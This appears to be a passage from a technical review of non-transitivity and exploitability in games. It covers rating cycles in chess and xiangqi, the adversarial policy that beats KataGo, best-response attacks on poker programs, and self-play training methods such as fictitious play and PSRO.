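Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, tested the hypothesis on human games, because programs set to a human level of strength don't necessarily play like humans. They collected over a billion game records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month, or 1.44 million for each year they analysed.

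Individual players seldom play each other often enough to fill a table, so Sanjaya and colleagues sorted the games by the players' Elo ratings and treated each narrow range of ratings as one policy. Each entry is the average score of players in one range against players in another, with equal weight on games as White and as Black. If a pairing had no games, they used the Elo ratings to predict the score.

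In each year from 2013 to 2020, and on both servers, the clusters were largest between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and rarely had many more than 50 members. The number of three-way cycles peaked in the same range. Most players have ratings in this range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be one reason many get stuck there. A player who wants to improve has to learn to deal with many styles, each of which counters some others.

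The data don't establish that cycles are most common at the ratings where most players are. A range of ratings contains thousands of people with different styles, and averaging over them hides cycles between individuals. It can also create false ones. If two ranges are 10 points apart, Elo predicts that the higher one scores 51.4%, and it would take nearly 5,000 games to distinguish that reliably from an even match. In many neighbouring pairs, the lower range could therefore appear stronger by chance. At the extremes, where there are few players, more of the table's entries are Elo's predictions instead of real results, and a table made entirely of such predictions has no cycles. Both effects could produce this peak even if cycles were equally common at every level.

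Policies with middling results will usually be in the most three-way cycles, whatever the game, because every such cycle through a policy includes one opponent it beats and one that beats it. The number of cycles therefore can't exceed the policy's wins multiplied by its losses. Among 101 policies, one that beats 50 of the others and loses to 50 can be in up to 2,500 cycles. One that beats 90 can be in at most 900, and one that beats 99 in at most 99.

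The same problems affect the evidence for Chinese chess, or xiangqi. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the rating-range method to a little over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK. It too found the largest clusters at middle ratings, and the most three-way cycles among policies with average win rates between 40% and 60%. But 10,000 games are very few for this purpose. Even 50 rating ranges would give 1,225 pairings, with about eight games each.

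Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program from the same training run. The first version beat the second 62% of the time, and the second beat the third 54% of the time. They then report that the second beat the first 63% of the time, which contradicts the first result, so they presumably mean that the third beat the first. Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, a 54% win rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 64%, so the cycle may not be real.

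The evidence from human games for a narrow tip is somewhat better, because Bertrand and colleagues analyzed results between individual strong players on Lichess. But they included no weaker players, so their analysis can't show that cycles become rarer as skill increases.

### Similarity as another explanation

Strong players may form few cycles because they play alike. Cebra and Strang (2024) show in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that groups of similar competitors approach a perfect ranking on average. The same result appears in related work when scores change smoothly with policies. A smooth function is almost linear over a small enough region, so A's score against B is roughly f(A) − f(B) for some rating f, which is the transitive part of a game.

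Even in the disc game, policies clustered away from the centre form a perfect ranking, whether or not they are skilled.

Top players study the same openings and learn from the same programs, so skill and similarity usually go together. A strong player with a very unusual style should still fit into the ranking if skill removes cycles, but cycles may return if similarity removes them. Cebra and Strang mention earlier work that found cycles in Go by training for diversity as well as performance, which supports the similarity explanation.

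### The Go adversary and the layers

Wang and colleagues present their adversary as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis. They argue that if Go becomes more transitive with skill, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Instead, KataGo forms a cycle with amateurs and the adversary.

A cycle has to lie inside one layer, so all three belong to the same layer, and so does everyone between the amateur and KataGo. For example, a professional who beats the amateur and loses to KataGo can't be in a higher layer, because every policy there beats KataGo, or in a lower one, because every policy there loses to the amateur. Because a single layer runs from amateurs to a superhuman program, the strict version of the hypothesis is almost uninformative about the range of skill that people care about.

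Nash clustering is much less sensitive. Suppose 100 human players are in perfect order, KataGo beats all of them, and the stronger player always wins. The table then has 101 layers and 101 clusters. Now suppose we add an adversary that always beats KataGo and loses to every human.

| | Layers | Clusters | Largest cluster | Three-way cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the adversary** | 101 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
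| **With the adversary** | 1 | 100 | 3 | 100 |

The first cluster now consists of KataGo, the adversary and the best human, each with a probability of one third. The other 99 humans still have a cluster each, although each is in a cycle with KataGo and the adversary. The clusters correctly show that the humans' ranking is intact, but their sizes don't show how many players are in cycles because of the adversary. A survey based on cluster sizes could therefore find a small top cluster even if the strongest program loses to an opponent that every human in the table can beat.

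One defence of the hypothesis is that KataGo isn't near the tip, which consists of policies close to perfect play. A superhuman program may still be far below that level. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful. Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to find the size of the largest layer without going through the entire game. Unless we can tell where the narrow part begins, a program's superhuman results are no evidence that it has reached it.

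### Sampled games and full games

A better reply is that the surveys were not designed to include players like the adversary, which learned to beat one frozen opponent. Apart from AlphaStar's exploiters, the policies in them were built to win, or to lose, against opponents in general. A table of general-purpose players can be almost perfectly transitive even if the full game, with every possible policy, is not.

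A cycle in a sample of policies is also a cycle in the full game, since adding policies doesn't change the results already in the table. But the full game may have cycles that the sample misses. New policies can merge layers but never split them, so a sample can make a game look more neatly layered than it is, but not less. The board-game tables had at most 2,000 policies each, and the noughts and crosses policies came from a set of up to 10^567.

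With this reply, the hypothesis still holds as a description of ordinary competition. To predict how KataGo will do against the usual players on a Go server, one can rely on a table of such players. But the hypothesis doesn't show that KataGo is safe from an opponent who is looking for its weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a training algorithm set to beat certain opponents may find a very weak policy that does so, and that cycles may therefore affect algorithms more than people. They also mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

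A larger random sample would be very unlikely to include the adversary, because almost every policy in the full game of Go plays nonsense and loses to KataGo. Wang and colleagues found theirs by training it directly against KataGo. They were looking for a cycle from the start, because an opponent that beat KataGo but lost to players KataGo beats had to be exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing better Go overall.

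## What exploitability is and how it is estimated

A policy's exploitability depends only on the opponent that does it the most damage. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where perfect play scores at least zero on average against anyone, the exploitability of a policy π is

e(π) = max φ(σ, π),

where σ ranges over every policy in the game, including those that would lose to everybody else. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, e(π) lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only for an equilibrium policy. A policy with exploitability e never scores below −e on average, so its win rate never falls below (1 − e)/2.

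A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because the best response, "always paper", scores 0.25 a game on average. "Always paper" has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because it loses every game to "always scissors". Yet it beats the first player on average, despite being four times as exploitable. Low exploitability doesn't guarantee wins either, because the even mix has an exploitability of 0 but breaks even on average against every opponent.

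The Go adversary scored 0.946 on average against KataGo. If each side played Black equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.946.

Many games favour one seat. In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Either player may then bet one more chip, which the other must match or fold. Under perfect play, the player who acts first loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, allow for this by averaging over the seats:

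e(π) = ½ [u₁ + u₂],

where u₁ is what a best response to π wins per hand when it acts first, and u₂ is what it wins when it acts second. Against perfect play, these are −1/18 and +1/18, which cancel out.

Some researchers report the sum without halving it and call it NashConv, which matters when comparing results. A player who folds every hand of two-player Texas hold'em loses one big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, in one seat and half a big blind in the other. Timbers and colleagues report the sum for this player, 1,500 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report half of it, 750.

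### Why a perfect Go player can be predictable

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always makes the same choice loses every game to an opponent who knows that choice. But in games like Go, where nothing is hidden and the players move in turn, a perfect player loses nothing by being predictable. Go programs are often predictable, but predictability alone doesn't explain why an adversary can beat them.

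Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing three or six stones will lose to correct play, because the opponent can always reduce the pile to the next multiple of three. The first player can therefore win every game by taking one stone and then always leaving a multiple of three, even if the opponent knows this strategy in advance.

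The same is true of Go, where working backwards from finished games would in principle give the best move in every position. The superko rule ensures that every game ends, and a half-point komi rules out ties, so one colour can always win with perfect play. A program that loses with both colours has therefore made a mistake in at least one game, whether or not its opponent could predict its moves.

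Suppose a program plays the pile game by the rule above, except that it takes one stone from a pile of five instead of two. If it can't leave a multiple of three, it takes one stone. When this program goes first, an opponent who moves at random beats it in one game out of eight, but an opponent who takes one stone, then one, then two beats it every time. When the program goes second, a perfect opponent wins however the program plays, so the program's exploitability is 1.

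In a game without chance or draws, any policy that never randomises has an exploitability of either 0 or 1, because a sequence of moves that beats it once from a position it should have won will beat it every time. A Go program that always plays the same move in the same position is therefore either perfect or certain to lose every game to some opponent. Randomness in a program's search can produce values in between, but exploitability is still a poor measure of how serious a Go program's mistakes are. That depends more on how hard the mistakes are to find and how many other programs share them.

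Poker is different because the cards are hidden. A player who bets only with good hands reveals them by betting, so a perfect player must sometimes bluff, and do so unpredictably. In Kuhn poker, if the first player passes, a perfect second player holding the jack bets a third of the time.

### Exact best responses

Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate a best response by hand. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) includes among its test opponents the "nit", a very cautious player who bets or matches a bet only with the king. The best response to the nit is to bluff with the jack and to fold the jack or queen whenever the nit bets. The table shows this strategy's average winnings with each card.

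| Best response's card | Acting first | Acting second |
|---|---|---|
| **King** | +1 | +1 |
| **Queen** | 0 | 0 |
| **Jack** | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | +0.167 | +0.333 |

For example, when the best response acts first with the jack, it bets. It wins one chip if the nit has the queen and folds, and loses two if the nit has the king, for an average of −0.5. The nit's exploitability is the best response's average winnings over the two seats, 0.25 chips per hand.

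In larger games, a computer does the same calculation for every decision, working back from the end. At each decision, it weights every hand the opponent might hold by the probability that the opponent would have played this way with that hand. The computer has to go through the whole game to do this. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points, and Johanson and colleagues completed the calculation in 2011. Lisý and Bowling credit much of the later progress in that game to researchers' ability to measure how far a policy was from equilibrium. No-limit hold'em, where players may bet any number of their chips, has over 10^160 decision points, and Timbers and colleagues put Go at about 10^170, so both games are far too large for an exact calculation.

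Exact figures for small games are still useful for comparing methods. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve tree-search programs, and selected them for winning games. They then measured exploitability as a separate test in Kuhn poker, the slightly larger Leduc poker, and liar's dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. For comparison, they included counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm designed to approximate an equilibrium. The search programs in the table used 1,000 simulations per move. Payoffs differ between the games, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

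| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random moves** | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| **Standard tree search** | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| **New tree search** | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| **CFR, 100 iterations** | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

In all three games, the standard search was at least 15 times as exploitable as CFR. Increasing the number of simulations per move from 20 to 1,000 reduced the standard search's exploitability by only 43% in Kuhn poker, 28% in Leduc poker and 22% in liar's dice. In Leduc poker, the new search was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than the standard search was with 1,000.

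A best response can only be computed against a fixed policy, but a search program's choices vary from run to run. Li, Schultz and colleagues therefore ran each search 20 times per decision and averaged the results. The resulting estimate tends to overstate exploitability slightly, because the best response also takes advantage of random errors in the averages.

They also tested a component that guesses an opponent's hidden cards or dice from earlier actions. Adding it raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21, which they attribute to adversaries being able to mislead the component. This explanation is plausible, but the standard errors of those two figures are 0.06 and 0.17, and the average increase across all the set-ups they tried was only about 0.06.

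### Local best response

Local best response, Lisý and Bowling's method for no-limit hold'em, plays hands against the program being tested and looks only one action ahead instead of working through the whole game. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program could hold. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies each probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This requires access to the program's policy.

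It then compares its own options, on the assumption that nobody will bet again after this action. Folding is worth 0. If the pot is P, the cost of staying in is c, and its chance of having the better hand at the end is w, then calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c.

A raise of a makes the program fold with some probability f. If the program doesn't fold, its remaining hands are usually better, so the chance of beating them is a different number, w′. The raise is worth

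fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, staying in costs nothing, and w is 40%. Checking is then worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the chance of beating the hands it doesn't fold is 25%, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 chips, so the method bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. The margin in every match between that year's top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They also tested a program that distinguishes every possible hand of cards but plans for only a few bet sizes. The table shows how much local best response won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on the bets it could make and the betting rounds in which it used them. In the other rounds, it only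 checked or called.

| Local best response's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Every-card program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fold or call, all four rounds** | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| **Also bet the pot or all its chips, last two rounds** | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| **56 bet sizes, all four rounds** | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| **56 bet sizes, last two rounds** | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The best attack on each of the four competition programs won over 3,180, at 97.5% confidence. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Some of the best poker programs of 2016 would therefore have lost less than a quarter as much to this attacker if they had folded every hand, even though the attacker looks only one action ahead.

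These programs solve a simplified version of poker that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. Grouping hands seems to cause most of their losses, since opponents could get most of their winnings with only two bet sizes, both probably included in the programs' plans. But removing the grouping isn't enough, because the program that treats every hand separately did well against bet sizes in its plan and still lost heavily to others.

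### Why a failed attack proves little

Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error due to the luck of the cards. The same is true of any attacker, including a trained one. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but there may still be one that the attacker didn't find if the attack fails.

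The every-card program shows that local best response can lose to an exploitable program. When both sides could use only the bet sizes the program was designed for, local best response lost 536 per hand, although a full best response wins 90 per hand under the same limits.

The exploitability of a policy that always calls is easy to calculate, so the policy can be used to test local best response. The best response waits until all the community cards have been dealt and bets all its chips if it is more likely than not to win. It does this in half of all hands and wins three quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, it earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response wins 0 if it can only fold or call, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the policy can't be exploited. It wins 34 if it can also bet the pot or all its chips from the start, and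 49 if it waits until the last two rounds to bet.

The results can also show that an attacker falls short of a true best response. An attacker allowed to bet in all four rounds can still choose to wait, so a true best response would never do worse than if it were barred from betting early. Local best response won 763 against Slumbot when it could bet in every round, but 3,763 when it had to wait. When allowed to, it bets before it has much information about the opponent's cards.

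Lower bounds on exploitability are also a poor way to rank programs. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable of the competition programs in their experiments, although it lost to Slumbot in the competition. Their best attack won 3,302 from Act1 and 4,020 from Slumbot, but a better attack might reverse the order.

### Training a best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb for valuing poker hands, and it isn't obvious what rule would work in another game. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns these values. Freezing the victim's policy makes it part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem.

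Their program trains much like AlphaZero. The main difference is that on the victim's turn, the search takes its move from the victim's policy instead of assuming that the victim plays as the attacker would. In games with hidden cards, it also samples the victim's possible hands with the correct probabilities, given how the victim has played so far. If the victim is too slow to query so often, a network trained to imitate it can take its place. This weakens the attack, but any winnings against the real victim still give a lower bound on its exploitability.

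Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on simple policies. Against a policy that moves at random, it achieved at least 90% of the possible score in every game they tried, including Go, where it won every match. They assumed that a true best response would also win every match. In limit hold'em, they could compare the method with local best response and with exact values. The figures here are NashConv values, which are twice the exploitability.

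| Victim | Trained best response | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always folds** | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| **Always calls** | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| **Moves at random** | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better than the trained attacker against the policy that always calls, because that policy exactly matches the assumption in its rule of thumb. Against random moves, local best response finds only 65% of the exploitability, while the trained attacker finds 90%.

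Timbers and colleagues also report that their method can exploit strong programs that use search, including several based on AlphaZero. They take this as evidence that such programs are vulnerable when legal play leads to situations unlike those in their training. The attack on KataGo uses the same approach of training against a frozen victim.

The tests on simple policies make the method's successes more credible, but they do little to show that a policy is hard to exploit when the method fails. An attacker that finds the best response to random moves could still miss a rare mistake by a strong player, because finding it may take a long sequence of moves that earns no reward until the end. Training also takes a lot of computing power, with each experiment using about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

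### The case of Liar's Poker

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used trained attackers to test Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. In the version they studied most, each player holds three digits from 1 to 3, and the players make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a bid and the bidder lets it stand, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them one if it isn't.

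In the two-player game, a trained best response won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly. Humans who had played for high stakes on Wall Street won 52% of 100 hands. With so few hands, the humans' true win rate could be from about 42% to 62%, so it isn't clear whether they were weaker than Solly or as effective as the trained best response.

In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained attackers against two copies of Solly, saved at different stages of its training. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against a very early version and about 0.25 against later ones. (Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2.) This suggests that Solly became less exploitable, although its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for this kind of attacker to find. Dewey and colleagues describe the scores as lower bounds. A larger attacking network did no better, so they concluded that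 network size wasn't the limit. The learning method or the length of training, which was a million steps, could still have limited the attackers.

With three players, even an exact best response would show only how much one player can gain when Solly plays both other seats. Solly's worst case could be a larger loss, with two opponents playing against a single Solly. In two-player zero-sum games, the best response's gain equals Solly's worst-case loss, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

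### Exploiting weak opponents and staying safe

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it can win much less than a best response. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium policy that Murgoci and colleagues use for comparison earns exactly zero against the nit when averaged over the seats, while a best response earns 0.25 chips per hand. The equilibrium policy bluffs too rarely against the nit and sometimes matches bets that the nit makes only with a king, though both behaviors are necessary against a better opponent.

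To win more, a player has to leave equilibrium and accept some risk. We can calculate this tradeoff exactly in rock-paper-scissors. The table shows three ways to play against the opponent who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score against this opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
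| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first step replaces scissors with paper and achieves two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the maximum risk. The second step replaces rock with paper, which adds only 0.083 to the score but triples the exploitability. Any mix that scores more than 0.167 against this opponent has an exploitability above one third. A moderate departure from equilibrium can therefore offer a much better balance of gain and risk than a full best response, especially if the player isn't sure about the opponent's habits.

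Murgoci and colleagues designed the poker program AlphaExploitem to avoid a fixed compromise. It adjusts its play to each opponent using a record of its earlier hands against that opponent. They trained it against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. The table gives average winnings in Leduc poker, in chips per hand. The last row is the average of the exact best-response values for the individual opponents.

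| | Opponents from training | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium policy** | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| **AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden** | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| **AlphaExploitem** | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| **Best response to each opponent** | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem captures about 72% of the possible winnings against opponents from its training and 60% against new ones. Hiding the earlier hands halves its winnings, which is good evidence that it adapts. But the new opponents are variations on the training opponents' styles, so the 60% figure doesn't show how well it would exploit an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

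The evidence that it is also safe is much weaker. Murgoci and colleagues tested its safety by playing it against an equilibrium policy, and it came close to breaking even. But a highly exploitable policy can do that too, because an equilibrium policy isn't designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. It wins nothing from the nit, and in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability only ties on average with "always rock", which is as exploitable as a policy can be.

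Adapting also creates a new risk, because an opponent could fold too often for 50 hands, wait for AlphaExploitem to start bluffing more, and then match its bets. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically test it against opponents who change their play, although one of their Kuhn poker opponents switches between two styles every 50 hands. An exact best response to AlphaExploitem would be much harder to calculate than one to an ordinary Leduc policy, because AlphaExploitem's choices depend on earlier hands, so the calculation would have to cover a whole session. Training an attacker against a frozen copy over full sessions would at least give a lower bound on its exploitability.

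## Why self-play leaves weaknesses and what other training methods change

A program that trains only against itself can stay exploitable for at least three reasons. It may learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat earlier ones. It may never encounter the positions an unusual opponent would create. Or it may encounter them often and still fail to learn the feature that decides the outcome. Training against a wider set of opponents directly counters forgetting. It helps with unfamiliar positions only if one of those opponents produces them, and it does little for a network that can't learn the deciding feature.

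### Chasing the latest opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play with exact best responses cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The program's exploitability stays at 1 throughout, although it appears to improve constantly because each version wins every game against the one before.

Real programs adjust their networks a little at a time instead of jumping to a best response, but small steps don't remove the problem. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a move by e^(η × score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The score is the move's average result against the current policy, and η is the step size. If the policy plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, then paper scores +0.1, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. The update therefore makes paper more likely, which later makes scissors attractive, and then rock. Close to the even mix, each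 update multiplies the policy's distance from it by about

√(1 + η²/3).

This is always more than 1. With η = 0.3, the distance grows by 1.5% per update and doubles about every 47 updates, so the policy spirals outwards towards the original cycle.

A developer can detect this kind of forgetting by playing the current version against saved old ones. Forgetting alone doesn't explain KataGo's losses to the Go adversary, because the adversary isn't an old version of KataGo.

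### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in every position that can arise in legal play. A champion doesn't need to know how to play most positions if it can always steer the game away from them.

They illustrate this with Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If there is one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player should take both counters from the heap of two. Every later move then removes exactly one counter, so the first player takes the last one. A program can learn this opening from a few games and always win when it goes first. But if it faces the heap of two with 57 single counters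 instead, it has to know whether 57 is odd or even. Self-play soon stops producing positions like this second one, because both sides have learned the opening.

Self-play trains a Go program on the positions that its own style of play leads to, so it may play others badly. This would be harmless if no opponent could bring about those positions, but one with a different style can steer the game into them. As the program improves, its training can even cover fewer kinds of position, because it stops making the moves that lead to some of them.

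AlphaZero-style programs add random noise to the move probabilities during training so that they encounter a wider range of positions. This noise is much more likely to produce one unusual move than a long, unusual plan. If a plan requires five specific moves and the program has a 2% chance of choosing each, it will play all five about once in 300 million attempts. By comparison, KataGo's original training run had about 4.2 million games.

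Search can make up for gaps in what the network has learned, but not reliably. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between the conventional chess program Stockfish 12 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela's search examined more than a million positions without finding the winning line. A conventional search would typically find it almost at once. Leela's search missed it even though the network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, its second-highest.

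### Features that a network fails to learn

A simple calculation solves Nim. It counts the ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
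|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **7** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **9** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of ones** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even, so that is the winning move.

Neural networks have trouble learning parity, which is whether a count, such as the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, is odd or even. Changing any one digit reverses the parity, so seeing most of the digits gives no hint of the answer. In chess or Go, by contrast, part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, so a network can start with a rough estimate and improve it.

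Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth had 11 and the seventh had 13. The researchers measured how often the policy part of the network ranked a winning move highest and how often the value part correctly predicted the winner. The policy was much better than random with five heaps, but almost indistinguishable from random with seven. The value predictions reached 90% accuracy with five heaps and a little over 60% with six, and stayed near 50% with seven.

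The player to move can win from most Nim positions, so 50% accuracy, which Zhou and Riis treat as random guessing, is too low a baseline for the value figures. With five heaps, only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions are losses. A network that called every position a win would also be right 90% of the time, so the five-heap result doesn't show that the network learned how to evaluate Nim. With seven heaps, about 94% of positions are wins, so 50% accuracy is far worse than calling every position a win. This fits their observation that the seven-heap network gave values close to zero for the positions after each opening move, since the sign of such a value is mostly noise.

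The policy results are stronger evidence, and they show that search doesn't always correct the network. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight. In more than four million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times. In one six-heap position, the network also rated losing moves above the winning one, but less confidently, and the search settled on the winning move somewhere between about 1,000 and 65,000 simulations.

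At the start of seven-heap Nim, the program's search found none of the winning moves after four million simulations. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of 9 as a winning move, but the winning move from that heap is to take three.) The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions had still risen for much of its training, because it was learning to beat those weak opponents without learning to play well.

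Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored separate probabilities and a value for every position, and trained it in the same way on five-heap Nim. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Since a table doesn't have to generalise from one position to another, this is good evidence that the network was the obstacle in the small game.

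They also gave each player their own heaps, so parity no longer mattered. The network learned this version within ten rounds of training. This control is weaker because the best strategy in the new game, taking one counter every time, is easier to learn than almost any strategy that depends on the position. The result shows that the training program worked, but not that parity was the only difficulty in ordinary Nim.

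The seven-heap failure probably has more than one cause. The game has 645,120 positions, and a random game lasts about 16 moves. If each of some 500 training rounds added 100 games, training would have covered roughly 800,000 positions, many of them repeats of the same few openings. The program therefore had to evaluate many positions it had never seen. Zhou and Riis also acknowledge that they tried only a limited range of network designs. Their network reads the heaps in order, although order makes no difference in Nim, and a design that ignores order might do better. The experiments show that AlphaZero-style training can fail on a game with a very simple solution, but they don't rule out that a different setup would succeed.

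### Fictitious play

A program can avoid adapting only to its latest version by training against all its past versions. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier policies. The result of training is this average rather than the final policy.

The table shows fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock and repeating the previous move when two moves are equally good. Each row shows the point just before the move changes.

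| Policies so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **10** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| **19** | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| **31** | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |
| **46** | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |

The newest policy still cycles and is always fully exploitable. But each round changes the average less, and the average gradually approaches the even mix. Its exploitability falls below 0.01 only after about 6,600 policies, partly because fictitious play gives equal weight to every past policy, including those that are no longer useful.

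Fictitious self-play applies the same idea to games that are too large to compute exact best responses. A learning program trains each new policy against randomly chosen saved policies, so the new policy is only approximately a best response. Brown's version has convergence guarantees when the complete payoff table is available, but they don't automatically carry over to approximate training.

### Policy-space response oracles

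The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, weights past policies according to an equilibrium among them, rather than equally, and computes a best response to that mixture. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a best response.

Lanctot and colleagues generalised this approach in 2017 as policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, with reinforcement learning as the oracle. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues call response to the Nash works as follows:

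1. Start with a population of one or more policies.
2. Play every pair of policies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2. If training can't find a policy that scores above zero against the mix, stop.

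In rock-paper-scissors, this takes only three policies.

| Population | Equilibrium mix | Best response | Exploitability of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| **Rock, paper** | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| **Rock, paper, scissors** | One third each | None scores above zero | 0 |

Paper gets all the probability in the second row because it beats rock. Ordinary self-play also trains scissors at this point, but it then drops paper and returns to rock. PSRO keeps all three strategies, so returning to rock would gain nothing.

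With exact best responses, the algorithm provably reaches an equilibrium in any symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many policies. No policy in the population can score above zero against the population's equilibrium mix, so a best response that does must be new. Because the game has finitely many policies, the algorithm eventually runs out of new ones to add and stops. At that point, no policy in the game scores above zero against the mix, so the mix has zero exploitability.

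The proof doesn't establish how long this will take. In the game where the higher number wins, an oracle that always returned the next number up would need a million policies. Exploitability may not fall along the way, as the first two rows of the table show. Measuring the scores also takes a lot of computation as the population grows, because 100 policies form 4,950 pairs.

In games like Go, the more serious limitation is that training only approximates a best response. PSRO may stop because no policy beats the mix or because training failed to find one that does. Any failed attack leaves the same uncertainty. A PSRO program is protected against the opponents its oracle can find, so if the oracle's network can't learn parity, for example, the population may never include an opponent that exploits this weakness.

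The mix plays each game with one policy, drawn from the population before the game starts. Each policy may be highly exploitable on its own, just as rock, paper and scissors are.

### Rectified Nash response

PSRO can stop too early if the aim is to exploit weak opponents as well as to avoid being exploited. In the disc game, any three policies that form a cycle around the centre can be mixed to tie with every opponent. Even if those policies beat one another by only 0.01, their mix is an equilibrium, and no best response can beat it. PSRO can then stop with a population in which no policy would win heavily against a poor player.

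Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the rectified Nash response to keep such a population growing. Each policy with a positive equilibrium probability trains separately, but only against policies it beats or ties. Rock therefore trains to beat scissors more decisively. In the disc game, this moves the policies outwards. Training them to fix their losses would move them inwards, because rock would become more like scissors to beat paper.

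The method aims to increase what Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

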